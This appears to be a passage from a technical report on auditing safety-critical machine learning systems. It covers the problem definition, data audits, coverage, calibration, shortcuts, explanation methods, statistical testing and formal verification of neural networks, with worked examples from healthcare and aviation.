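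A simplified example shows why better prediction would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition costs \$2,000 a year in one group and \$1,600 in the other. With perfect prediction, a patient with a predicted cost of \$8,000 has four conditions in the first group but five in the second. The more accurately the network predicts cost, the more closely it reproduces this gap. More data, a different algorithm and a flawless implementation would not have fixed the problem, and later tests cannot find it as long as they use cost as the right answer.

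Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers then trained three predictors in the same way, changing only the target variable. The table describes the patients whom each predictor placed in the top 3 percent:

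| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predict reasonably well, and a developer could defend any of them, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

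The doctors, who were the human check in this design, corrected little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Randomly choosing patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9 percent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer kept the data and the training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the new target included health and the bias was measured by counting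 illnesses. By the time of publication, the researchers had begun an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to build better health measures into a future version.

An auditor can repeat the key check on other systems by asking for data on an outcome closer to the harm than the target variable is, and comparing that outcome across groups of people with the same score. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health, since people with poor access to care also get fewer diagnoses, but here blood pressure and blood sugar readings showed the same pattern. The check also requires access to information. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, scores and objective, and data on the patients' later health, but outside researchers seldom get all four.

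### Operating conditions and costs fitted to data

People chose cost as the target, but in other projects developers derive part of the problem definition from data. Experts traditionally write a system's operating conditions by hand, which works poorly when the conditions depend on each other in complicated ways, as landing speed depends on weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the conditions from recordings of past operation.

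Each recorded situation $x_i$ is a point whose coordinates are quantities such as speed and altitude. The method puts a bump $\alpha_i$ around each point, with a height of 1 at the point itself and falling towards 0 with distance. It then combines the bumps into one score for any new situation $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A situation where two bumps each have height 0.6 scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the score reaches a threshold, the situation counts as inside the operating conditions. Developers decide what share of valid situations they are willing to exclude by mistake, then calibrate the threshold to that share on held-out recordings. If they also have examples from outside the operating conditions, the method narrows the bumps that reach those examples until the examples score low enough.

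Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two parts of an experimental aircraft collision avoidance system whose operating conditions they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the part that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99 percent of the test situations that the method accepted were within the known operating conditions. But with an error budget of 10 percent, it recognised only 59 percent of the valid test situations for the vertical part and 46 percent for the horizontal part. The 10 percent applies to situations like those in the recordings, and the recordings did not cover large parts of the known operating conditions.

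In another test, the researchers excluded a region from the vertical data. The convex hull, a simple boundary stretched around all the remaining points, wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of test situations in that region. The new method accepted 4.2 percent, and only 0.55 percent after the researchers gave it the region's points as examples of what lies outside the boundary.

So the method is cautious, at least about situations nobody has recorded, but it cannot determine whether the recorded ones were safe. If crews regularly flew in dangerous conditions without incident, the method includes those conditions. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and see the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside expert judgement.

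An auditor should also check whether developers took both the operating conditions and the training data from the same recordings. If they did, the data will almost inevitably appear to cover the conditions. Comparing the recordings with a list of conditions that experts wrote separately avoids this circularity. Conditions that appear only on the experts' list have no training data, and those that appear only in the recordings are either ones the experts forgot or ones in which nobody should have been operating.

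Developers can fit costs to data too. In a common approach, they show people pairs of outcomes, ask which one is worse, and choose the costs $C$ so that the formula matches the share of people who call $a$ worse than $b$:

$$P(a \text{ worse than } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(a) - C(b))}}$$

If 90 percent of clinicians call $a$ worse, its fitted cost is 2.2 units higher. This gap reflects how many clinicians agree, not how much worse $a$ is. Everyone agrees that death is worse than a rash, and nearly everyone agrees that a rash is worse than a mild itch, although the first difference in severity is much larger. When the answer is unanimous, the formula has no finite solution, so the fitting program's settings determine the size of the gap. An auditor should therefore compare the fitted costs with the severity classes, and ask who answered and which pairs they saw.

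### Whether this is the easiest stage to inspect

Much of the problem definition is in ordinary language, so a pilot, a nurse or a patient can read a list of hazards and object to it, which they could not do with a million weights. Engineers can also turn many written requirements into automatic checks. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 22 driving videos with 243 requirements in formal logic, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Six modern detection models, trained in the usual way, broke at least one requirement in at least 89 percent of their predictions at every confidence threshold tested.

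Their medical example has one requirement, that a patient's predicted risk of developing diabetes within ten years must not be lower than the risk within five. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained separate models for each period from one to ten years, and the neural networks broke the rule for over 99 percent of patients. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, broke it for about 20 percent. Accuracy scores did not reliably reveal the fault, but anyone who had written the rule down could have found it. The developers could have written the rule before they collected any data.

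The National Academies note that nobody knows how to specify formally that an image contains a car. The training labels then have to serve as the definition, and an auditor can sample them but cannot read them as they would written requirements.

Completeness is the larger problem. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) defines aviation software requirements as complete when every later artefact traces back to an intention and evidence backs every intention. An auditor can verify both conditions, but doing so won't reveal a hazard that nobody thought of, because there is no intention or artefact to trace. The autobrake table would therefore pass despite its missing row.

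Structured methods narrow the gap. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal way to build accident scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check them for completeness. But the check depends on the quality of the underlying control structure. If the diagram omits the mechanic who can disconnect the throttle switch, the four questions about commands will never be asked about the mechanic's work.

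The National Academies suggest having several teams develop the requirements independently and treating good agreement as an important sign of validity. An auditor can also estimate how many hazards the teams missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If its 30 hazards are likewise 60 percent of the total, there are 50 hazards, of which the teams together found 46 and missed four. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But a hazard that one team overlooks is often hard for the other to see, so the teams probably missed more than four.

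The problem definition is the easiest stage to read and criticise, and an auditor who finds a wrong cost or a missing hazard can prove it to anyone. But no audit can show that the definition is complete. The National Academies expect systems in open environments to meet new objects and situations even within their stated operating conditions, and the prostate cancer system's unlisted hazard was discovered only in clinical use. The hazard list therefore needs an owner and a procedure for adding to it after approval, and an auditor can check for both.

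## Auditing the model and its data

Modelling supplies the probabilities $P$ in the decision formula. A model has to describe the present state of the world, how that state will change, and how the sensors can be wrong. These descriptions depend on each other. Suppose that another aircraft is in a camera's view in 1 percent of frames. A detector reports 95 percent of the aircraft that are there, but it also reports an aircraft in 1 percent of the empty frames. (These numbers are invented.) After one report, the probability that an aircraft is really there is

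$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.49$$

If the false report rate is 5 percent, the probability is only 0.16. Anyone who accepts the model's estimate of the present state therefore also accepts an assumption about sensor error.

Engineers can derive each description from physics, estimate it statistically, or train a network to supply it:

| | Physics | Statistics | Network |
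| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present state | Altitude calculated from air pressure | Position averaged over several radar readings, with fitted weights | Runway found in a camera picture |
| Future behaviour | An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 25 feet each second | How often pilots turn or level off, counted from recordings | A pedestrian's path predicted from video |
| Sensor error | Radar accuracy calculated from the properties of its pulse | Spread of errors measured against surveyed positions | Confidence score attached to each detection |

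The physics column is the easiest to read. An auditor can check the units and constants and look for hidden assumptions, such as a constant rate of descent. Statistical estimates, such as those in the encounter models that engineers build from radar data, are harder. Each number has a meaning, but its accuracy depends on the counts used to estimate it. A neural network is the hardest to read because its individual weights have no meaning on their own.

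Some network outputs are easier to check than others. An auditor can compare a detected runway with a map immediately, and a predicted path with the real one a few seconds later. The auditor can check a confidence score only over many pictures, because any single answer is either right or wrong.

### A data audit, step by step

Nobody can understand a model by reading its weights, so the auditor has to examine the data that produced them. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020. They treated the data as part of the specification, as the National Academies did, and knew of no method at the time for certifying software based on machine learning.

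EASA's guidance for machine learning applications fills part of the gap with a list of objectives that works well as an audit checklist. EASA has released a proposed new issue of the guidance for consultation, but EASA still emphasizes data. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting, it lists controls on the collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness of data as part of AI assurance.

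The audit starts with the requirements on the data. EASA wants developers to list every parameter of the ODD, with its range and its dependence on other parameters. For a camera, these include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, which a description of the flight would leave out. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes processes for writing such a specification. Developers then state how accurate, complete and recent the data must be. The dates on the documents are worth comparing, because requirements written after the data arrived tend to describe whatever the team already had.

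The auditor next checks the data's provenance. EASA expects developers to trace every data set back to its source, through all intermediate versions, and to show that they can repeat each operation. An auditor can pick twenty test pictures at random and ask the team to recreate them from the raw files.

Data cleaning deserves particular attention. EASA's guidance mentions gaps in radar tracks and says that teams generally fill missing values with the mean of the data set. If an aircraft is descending through 3,000 feet and the mean altitude in the data is 18,000, filling a gap this way records the aircraft 15,000 feet too high. Removing outliers is also risky, because a near-collision may look like one.

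Labels define the right answers, so wrong labels damage both training and testing. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues require each box to contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Their evidence is that the labelling staff were trained and that someone checked a random sample of boxes. But the staff training they describe covers partly hidden vehicles, while the requirement is about signs. This is probably a slip in the paper, though in a real safety case an auditor should query it. The rate of labelling errors also limits what a test can show. If 1 percent of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect network will appear to be wrong 1 percent of the time, and the test cannot confirm a true error rate of 0.1 percent.

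The developers need three separate data sets: a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to choose between candidate models, and a test set for the final check. For safety-related applications, EASA says that the test set should have no data points in common with the other two. This rule is too weak for video, because at 30 frames a second a random split puts near-copies of most test frames into the training set, even though no frame appears in both. The team should instead split the data by flight, patient or hospital. Repeated testing also makes the test set less independent. EASA warns that if a poor test result leads developers to change the data or the training, they may need a new test set, so an auditor should ask how many times the team has run the test.

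A data set is representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they do in service. For simple quantities, a standard statistical test can check this. Suppose that 30 percent of landings take place at night, but only 240 of 1,000 landing pictures show night landings, instead of the expected 300. The chi-square statistic is

$$\frac{(240 - 300)^2}{300} + \frac{(760 - 700)^2}{700} \approx 17.1$$

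Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so these pictures do not represent the time of day correctly. EASA warns that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list all possible backgrounds.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to make a data set unrepresentative. Paterson and colleagues want equal numbers of each road sign, so in their example the team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed limit signs. They also want difficult cases to be overrepresented in the verification data. The overall failure rate then depends on how many test pictures show each condition. If half the test pictures are foggy, and a network fails on 10 percent of foggy pictures and 1 percent of clear ones, it fails on 5.5 percent of the test. On roads that are foggy 2 percent of the time, it would fail on about 1.2 percent of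 pictures. An auditor therefore needs the failure rate for each condition as well as the average.

### Covering the operating conditions

Representative data contain few examples of rare conditions, so an auditor also has to check coverage, meaning whether the data include every relevant combination of conditions. One method in EASA's guidance divides the range of each parameter into bins and counts the data points in each combination of bins, or cell. With 8 parameters and 10 bins for each, there are 100 million cells. At one test a minute, testing each cell once would take 190 years, and a ninth parameter would make that 1,900 years. Random testing is even slower because it often repeats cells that already have data. Even if all cells were equally likely, filling every one would take about 1.9 billion random tests.

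EASA asks developers to cover all pairs of parameters when they evaluate performance. Eight parameters with ten bins each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of bins, for a total of 2,800. Each test covers 28 of these combinations, so a few hundred well-chosen tests are enough. But a detector might fail only when fog, low light and a half-hidden sign occur together. If each of these conditions is one of its parameter's ten bins, a set of 200 tests designed to cover pairs has about a one in five chance of including all three in the same test.

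EASA also wants the test data to cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level" of completeness, but it does not set that level. Its MLEAP research project (2022–2024) looked for ways to meet such objectives. In its guidance, EASA concludes from the project that assessing completeness requires several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to reduce the number of parameter combinations to check for data. Developers group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, divide the rest into bins, and list the bins without data.

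The researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five variables are the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. This is already a small set, so there was nothing to group:

| Stage | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| All variables (100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 bins) | 55,296,000 |
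| One bin each for the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice | 192,000 |
| After removing unreachable conflicts and diverging aircraft | 76,416 |
| Cells of these that existing data cover | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The last reduction, of about 60 percent, is the paper's headline result. Part of it comes from simple physics. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near-collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. With $\tau$ seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the altitude difference is at most

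$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\ 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}$$

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, and all cells above it can be removed. With more than about 26 seconds left, the formula removes no cells. The rest of the reduction comes from encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The existing data had 1.97 million rows but filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues then removed some cells, including more than two thirds of the filled ones, so coverage fell from 3.36 to 2.62 percent. They expected a low figure because they had generated the data for other purposes. The useful output is the list of 74,415 remaining empty cells, which developers can turn into new test scenarios.

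Each reduction is an engineering claim, and some can be challenged. By far the largest reduction came from giving two variables a single bin each. The previous advice influences the next advice, so a test with one previous advice is weak evidence about the other eight. Restoring all nine values would raise the final count to 687,744 cells. The other aircraft flew level in all the scenarios, so the result does not cover encounters where it climbs or descends.

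Removing the diverging aircraft is also questionable. If an aircraft is descending safely away from another, a wrong instruction to climb could bring it back into conflict. An auditor would want tests for this failure.

A covered cell is one in which at least one test took place, whether or not the network gave the right answer. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study a proof of concept. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes a check on what happens between two neighbouring training examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

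$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \bigl| f(\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha) x_2) - \alpha f(x_1) - (1-\alpha) f(x_2) \bigr|$$

If this value is small, the network's output stays close to a straight line between the two examples, with no unexpected spikes. Finding the maximum requires a proof about the network, and Dietterich notes that the available methods may not scale.

### Calibration

To check whether a network's confidence levels are calibrated, testers group its answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pictures:

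| Stated confidence | Pictures | Right answers | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 99% | 500 | 470 | 94% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pictures: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.7 percentage points. This average can look modest even though the network makes six times as many errors as it should among its most confident answers. If the system acts without further checks at 99 percent confidence, the last row matters far more than the average.

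The average is even less useful when a decision depends on small probabilities. In the earlier cockpit example, the model estimated a collision probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.002, which was enough to suppress the alert. This underestimate adds only 0.15 percentage points to the calibration error. Testers should therefore check calibration near the threshold where the system's action changes.

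Calibration also depends on how common each condition is. Suppose a network is calibrated for a clinic where 10 percent of patients have a tumour, and it gives one patient a probability of 50 percent. The scan has raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine. In a screening programme where 1 percent of people have a tumour, the same scan would raise the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, which is a probability of about 8 percent. Balancing the training classes, as in the road sign example, creates the same problem unless developers correct for it afterwards.

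Calibration alone does not make a network useful. If 1 percent of people have a tumour, a network that outputs 1 percent for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose whom to examine.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Dietterich points out that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the inputs in service fall mostly in a region that the training data covers poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

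This restriction also applies to the generalisation bounds that EASA asks developers to provide. Such a bound limits the gap between a network's error rate on its training data and its expected error rate in service. EASA gives one classical version:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d \log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures the complexity of the model family, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. If $N$ and $d$ are both one million and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 83 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose and suggests using a large test set to get tighter ones.

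The novelty detectors in the National Academies' scheme flag out-of-distribution inputs, such as a picture from a camera with a cracked lens. They score each input and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. One framework in EASA's guidance tests whether a detector accepts data from inside the distribution and rejects data from outside it. These two requirements conflict. At ten pictures a second, a false alarm rate of 1 percent means 360 false alarms an hour, so developers will want a less sensitive threshold, which lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

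According to Dietterich, deep learning has brought major improvements, but no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), Dietterich and Guyer proposed that image detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, a detector may miss an unknown object that appears next to a familiar one.

A developer can reasonably claim a measured detection rate for named kinds of unfamiliar input, but has no comparable support for claiming that the system will always recognise when it has left its operating conditions. Even an imperfect detector is useful after deployment, because a rising number of anomalies can reveal a new failure mode before it harms anyone.

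### Shortcuts in medical images

A network can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. It may have learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but does not cause it, like the snow behind the bears. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, studied shortcuts with 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana University.

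The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The networks probably used the hospital as a shortcut. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks could also identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9 percent of cases. To test this explanation, the researchers selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both institutions or ten times as common at one of them. The tenfold difference improved results on images from those institutions but not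 on images from Indiana.

This network would have passed on an ordinary test set, even one that shared no patients with the training set. An auditor can look for the same problem by comparing disease rates across the data sources and testing whether a simple network can tell the sources apart. If the rates differ and the simple network succeeds, the developers need test results from a hospital that contributed no training data.

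Shortcuts were still easy to produce six years later. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knees do not plausibly contain this information, and the researchers linked the predictions to other patterns in the images. The study shows that predicting better than chance is poor evidence that a network uses medically relevant features. It does not show how often approved medical products have such faults, because the networks tested were small and standard.

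### What explanation methods give an auditor

Explanation methods seem to offer a direct way to find shortcuts. The most familiar kind produces a saliency map, which colours each pixel according to its estimated influence on the answer. If the map highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the model appears to be using the label as a shortcut. EASA counts explainability during development as support for the claim that a network has no unintended function.

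The evidence for relying on these methods is weak. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to use shortcuts and then tested whether explanations revealed them. They examined saliency-type methods, methods based on human concepts, and methods that identify influential training examples. All were ineffective when the user did not already know what the shortcut was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The saliency-type methods could also point to a shortcut in networks that did not use one.

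Saliency maps perform poorly even at the simpler task of marking where disease appears on an X-ray. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists, and all seven did significantly worse. The best method did worst relative to the radiologists on small or complicated shapes. Part of the gap may come from networks that relied on the wrong part of the image, which an accurate map would show. An auditor who sees a strange map therefore cannot easily tell whether the network or the map is at fault.

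Changing the input gives better evidence. If a map suggests that a network relies on the hospital label, testers can cover the label in 1,000 X-rays and count how many answers change. They can also paste the label onto images from another hospital. These tests measure the network's behaviour, so their results hold even if the map was wrong. A map that shows nothing suspicious should carry almost no weight in a safety case.

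## Auditing the algorithm that produces the decision

After people have set the costs and the model has supplied the probabilities, an algorithm still has to choose the action. An auditor needs something to compare that choice with, and the amount available depends on the kind of algorithm:

| How the system produces the action | What an auditor can check it against | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
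| Written rules | The requirement behind each rule | Situations nobody wrote a rule for |
| Optimisation over an explicit model | The decision formula: no other action may have a lower expected cost | Approximations in the solver, and whether it finishes in time |
| A network that approximates a known function | The function's value at any input | Inputs between the tested ones |
| A policy learned by trial and error | General properties, such as forbidden actions, and the total reward | Whether a particular action was right |

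Written rules are the easiest to audit, because a person can read them and a computer can often test every combination of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, for example, have 1,048,576 combinations, and a program can check them all for rules that conflict or situations that no rule covers.

For optimisation, the formula is the specification. When decisions follow one another, the cost of an action includes whatever it leads to later. The algorithm therefore works out an expected total cost $Q$ for each state $s$ and action $a$, where $s'$ is the next state:

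$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the developers have stored these totals in a table, an auditor can recompute the right-hand side for each entry without repeating the optimisation. For a problem with a fixed end, such as an encounter that lasts at most a minute, the table is optimal for the model if every entry matches its recomputed value. It may still be wrong for the real world if the model is inaccurate.

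When a network replaces the table, the table serves as its specification. If every cost the network outputs is within $\varepsilon$ of the table's value, the action it selects costs at most $2\varepsilon$ more than the best one, because the network can underestimate the cost of a bad action by up to $\varepsilon$ and overestimate the cost of the best action by the same amount.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. If it is learned by trial and error, no specification gives the correct actions. Tambon and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning has no fixed data set, because the policy's actions generate the data, and that the only feedback is a reward. An auditor who sees a car merge into a lane can't look up whether it merged at the right moment. The auditor can rerun the scene in a simulator with a different action and compare the rewards, but this only shows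 which action gets a higher reward. Delseny and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their analysis and called supervised learning before deployment a reasonable first step towards certification.

### What failure-free tests can show

Where there is no complete specification, much of the evidence has to come from tests. The earlier figure of three billion failure-free hours for a claim of one in a billion comes from $(1-p)^n$, the chance that a component with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ independent trials in a row. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

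$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds for small $p$. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so claiming a rate below one failure in a billion hours then takes about 4.7 billion hours of testing in total.

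For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.61, so *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives 4.61 million successful tests as enough to claim one failure in a million. The paper's test environment ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core, so one core would finish in about four hours. With 200 cores, running enough tests to claim one failure in a billion would take less than a day.

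For small programs, then, meeting the requirements for valid tests is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Somebody has to know the right answer to each test. The tests also have to be representative, which in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) means that a case comes up in testing with the same probability as in operation. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a camera that looks at the open world. The trials must also be independent, or the analysis must allow for their correlation. Frames from a single landing are so correlated that ten thousand of them are much closer to one independent trial than to ten thousand.

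Nobody expects safety-critical software to fail in service, so counting failures cannot show whether a development standard works. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to validate a theory in which following the standard gives an assessor some confidence that the software has no faults. If that confidence is 90 percent, the software has at least a 90 percent chance of running for any number of hours without failing, however unreliable it would be if it did have faults. This reasoning is hard to apply to a large image network, because its developers already know that it gives some wrong answers.

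### Simulation and importance sampling

Simulators allow trials that would be too dangerous or too slow in reality, and importance sampling concentrates those trials on conditions where failures are likely. In a hypothetical example, a collision avoidance system fails only when the other aircraft turns sharply at the last moment. Such turns occur in one encounter in a million, and the system fails in one of every 1,000 of them. The overall failure rate is one in a billion encounters, so ordinary simulation would need about a billion runs to produce one failure.

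A tester can instead simulate 100,000 encounters that all contain a late turn, and will see about 100 failures. Each failure then counts for only a millionth, because that is how rare late turns are. In general, the tester draws cases $x_i$ from a distribution $q$ in place of the real distribution $r$ and corrects with weights:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, F(x_i)$$

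Here $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the system failed in case $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The example gives $\frac{100}{100{,}000} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}$, with a standard error of about 10 percent.

That 10 percent covers only random sampling error. If late turns actually happen once in 100,000 encounters, the true failure rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the discrepancy. If the system also fails during gentle turns, the tester will miss those failures because $q$ never produced a gentle turn. The simulated aircraft, sensors and pilots also have to behave like real ones in the rare situations for which there are the fewest recordings. Importance sampling therefore replaces three billion hours of testing with claims about the model, which the auditor has to check as part of the modelling stage.

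### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification tries to prove that a network satisfies a property for every input in a stated range, rather than testing a sample of inputs. For example, a network might have one input $x$, between −1 and 1, that represents the scaled height difference between two aircraft. It has two neurons, and each applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

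$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The output $y$ is the size of the difference regardless of its sign. Suppose that the requirement is for $y$ never to exceed 1.5. The simplest method passes intervals through the network:

1. The input $x$ lies in [−1, 1], and so does $-x$.
2. ReLU removes the negative part, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in [0, 1].
3. The sum $y$ therefore lies in [0, 2].

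This result is true but too loose to prove the requirement. The interval method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, but they depend on the same $x$ and cannot both be 1. Splitting the input range recovers this information. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, then $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

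A better bound can avoid the split. The line $(z+1)/2$ never falls below $\max(0,z)$ between −1 and 1, so $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (-x+1)/2$. Adding these two bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$.

Practical tools build on these two ideas. An abstraction method replaces the network's exact behaviour with simpler outer bounds, such as an interval or a pair of lines. It is fast, but when the bounds are too loose it can only return "unknown". An exact solver keeps splitting the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons can have up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. The strongest tools compute linear bounds first and split only where those bounds are too loose to give an answer.

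### What the 2026 verification competition handled

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far such tools have come. Thirteen tools ran on the same problems with time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. "Solved" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample. These are some of its results:

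| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten requirements on the turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Stability, monotonicity and expected output ranges | 62 of 62 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class after a small change to the image | 160 of 200 |
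| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Same class after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class after a small change to the image | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same class after a small change to the image | 36 of 45 |

Difficulty depends on more than network size. The tool handled all 18 problems on VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, but only 61.5 percent of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the transformer set excluded easy problems, while some of the VGG16 problems changed only a single pixel. Transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and each kind needs its own bounds. On the traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any sign stable.

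Splitting makes a large difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without splitting. It found 544 proofs in the main track, while the winner found 1,982.

A verifier is also a program, so an auditor needs a reason to trust its answers. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. A false proof there would probably go unnoticed, because the designers of those problems had already removed most of the ones with known counterexamples. ACT made ten errors on other problems. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that others can check. An auditor could then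 rely on a small checking program instead of trusting a large verifier.

### Why a robust answer can be wrong

Most of the image problems in the competition concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input $x$ if every nearby input gets the same answer:

$$\max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

For the vision transformers, $\varepsilon$ was 1/255, which lets each colour value move by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The property is useful because tiny changes that no person would notice can flip an ordinary network's answer. But the formula does not require the answer to be correct, so a tool can prove stability around a wrong answer just as well as around a right one. A network that outputs "no runway" for every picture is perfectly robust. The two vision transformers classified only about 60 and 62 percent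 of ordinary test images correctly.

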